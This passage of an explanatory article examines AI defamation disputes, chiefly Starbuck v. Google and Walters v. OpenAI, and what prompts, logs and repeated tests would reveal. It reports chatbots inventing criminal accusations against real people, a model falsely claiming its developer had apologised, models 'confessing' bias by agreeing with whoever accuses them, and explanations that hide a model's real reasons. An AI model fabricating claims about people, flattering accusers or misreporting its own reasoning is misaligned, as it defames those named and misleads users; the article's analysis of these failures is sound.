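Other "admissions" in the complaint are false. When Starbuck asked Bard in 2023 whether it had lied about him, it answered that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised. Starbuck says Google had done neither. In August 2025, Gemma withdrew a false accusation as a fabrication, but in the same answer made new false claims about what the invented accusers had alleged.

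Starbuck writes that the confessions came when somebody "pressed" or "probed" the chatbot. A user who accuses a model of bias is asking it to explain that bias, and training on feedback can reward agreement with the user. A confession obtained this way may itself be a fabrication prompted by the accusation.

Research gives little reason to trust models' self-reports. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models began to favour A and justified their choices in writing without mentioning the pattern. Those explanations were about answers the models had just given, not decisions that people made during their training.

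Models have a limited ability to report on themselves. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Even a perfect score would not help Starbuck much, because detecting an active concept is very different from knowing why a company trained a model as it did.

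A chatbot's account of its own instructions can be better evidence than its account of its developer's motives, because the model can copy text from its prompt, as Grok did with the line in its system prompt about Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Gemini is not known to have been given any comparable text about Google's motives. Legal discovery could uncover such text, for example an instruction that named Starbuck.

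The confessions are also easy to test. Someone could ask Gemini in 50 new conversations how many people had received false information about Starbuck. If the answers range from thousands to millions, the figures are made up. The tester could then accuse Gemini of bias against a left-wing activist and an invented activist. If it admits bias against both of them as well as Starbuck, its confessions show only that it tends to agree with accusations.

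### Walters and the full record of a conversation

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights commentator, sued OpenAI in Georgia over a single conversation in 2023. Because the case reached discovery, much more is known about how the false statement arose. The fullest account is in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but its account cites logs of the conversations and sworn testimony. In April 2025, the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) opened sealed parts of the record to the public.

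On 3 May 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who sat on the foundation's board, pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then started a new conversation and supplied only a link. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't access the internet or read documents there, but after "a series of unsuccessful attempts" (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*), it produced a summary. The summary falsely named Walters as the defendant and accused him of a financial crime.

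The record rules out most of the usual explanations:

- **Retrieval.** Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not connected to the internet, so no web page supplied the claim.
- **A learned account of the lawsuit.** The model had little knowledge of events after 2021, and the foundation filed its complaint in 2023. The model couldn't have learned what the complaint contained.
- **A false premise about Walters.** The request that Riehl sent with the link asked for the accusations "against the defendant" and did not mention Walters.

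Fabrication is the remaining explanation. Riehl's two conversations also form a useful, though accidental, experiment, because he asked for a summary of the same document in both, on the same day. ChatGPT was accurate when it had the text and invented a summary when it had only the web address. The address included the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint", which gave the model just enough for a plausible guess.

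Riehl's persistence probably contributed as well. He wasn't trying to obtain a false statement, and his requests contained no false premise, but each repeated request pushed the model towards a summary it had no means of writing. ChatGPT correctly said that it couldn't open the link, but described the document anyway a few messages later.

Even this record doesn't show why the model named Walters. He acted as a spokesperson for the foundation, so the training text may have mentioned them together. In that case, the model attached the wrong role to a real connection, as it probably did with the Australian mayor Brian Hood.

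Riehl and Walters later tried to reproduce the error, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that ChatGPT repeated it. That fits a one-off fabrication better than a learned falsehood. But the brief's summary doesn't give the number of attempts, and a few failures prove little. After ten failed attempts, the upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate would still be 26%. OpenAI might also have changed the model in the meantime.

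Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for three independent reasons, none of which required her to determine how the model had produced the claim. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes the weight the judge gave to ChatGPT's warnings and contradictions. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl also knew that the model's information ended before the lawsuit began, and he had established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

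Google relied on this decision in the Starbuck case, but Adams found it a poor comparison because Cason had ruled after discovery. OpenAI could cite what the journalist had typed and the warnings on his screen, while Google asked Adams to assume that its warnings had reached the relevant users and that Starbuck had manipulated the chatbot.

### The records that would settle such disputes

The three cases differ most in what each side has disclosed.

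| Record | Blackburn | Starbuck v. Google | Walters v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One question quoted in full | One quoted, a few paraphrased | Logs of both conversations |
| Model | Gemma, version not given; Castro got the same error from a Gemma 3 model | Gemma, Gemini and "Google AI", versions not given | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Web search | Not stated | Not stated | Not available to the model |
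| Repeated runs | Reported by Castro without counts | None with counts | Later attempts failed, number not given |

The most important evidence is the prompts, including every earlier message in the conversation. In Starbuck's case they would show how many of the 22 statements answered leading questions, and whether anyone mentioned the Capitol riot before the chatbots did. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) raised the question of how courts should treat such material during Starbuck's earlier lawsuit against Meta. If Starbuck or his colleagues typed the questions, they may have copies. Google may have logs of those conversations, and of the ones with the strangers Starbuck describes.

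The exact model and its settings would also help identify the cause. AI Studio lets users change the temperature, and a setting of 2 would make strange answers much more likely than a setting of 0.5, so the temperature used would be relevant to Google's claim that Starbuck misused developer tools. Search logs would show whether Gemini had retrieved news stories about the Meta lawsuit before it repeated the false claim.

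With these records, an independent examiner could repeat each of the 22 conversations 100 times on the same model with the same settings, then repeat them with neutral questions and with other activists' names. If the false accusations appear mainly after leading questions, Google's account is largely right. If they appear after neutral questions about activists on every political side, the model is fabricating in general. If they appear after neutral questions about Starbuck but not about comparable people, something in the model or its instructions is specific to him.

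Even that last result wouldn't prove deliberate engineering, since a learned association could have the same effect. The examiner would need to test Starbuck's theory by searching for his name in Google's system prompts, its guidelines for the people who rate answers, and the examples it used in later training. Google could check the figure of 2,843,917 by counting the logged conversations that mention him and having people read a random sample of the answers.

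Much of this depends on whether the model remains available. Anyone who has downloaded Gemma or Llama can keep testing it for years, but Google can retire a version of Gemini at any time, and after that nobody outside the company can ask it the question again.
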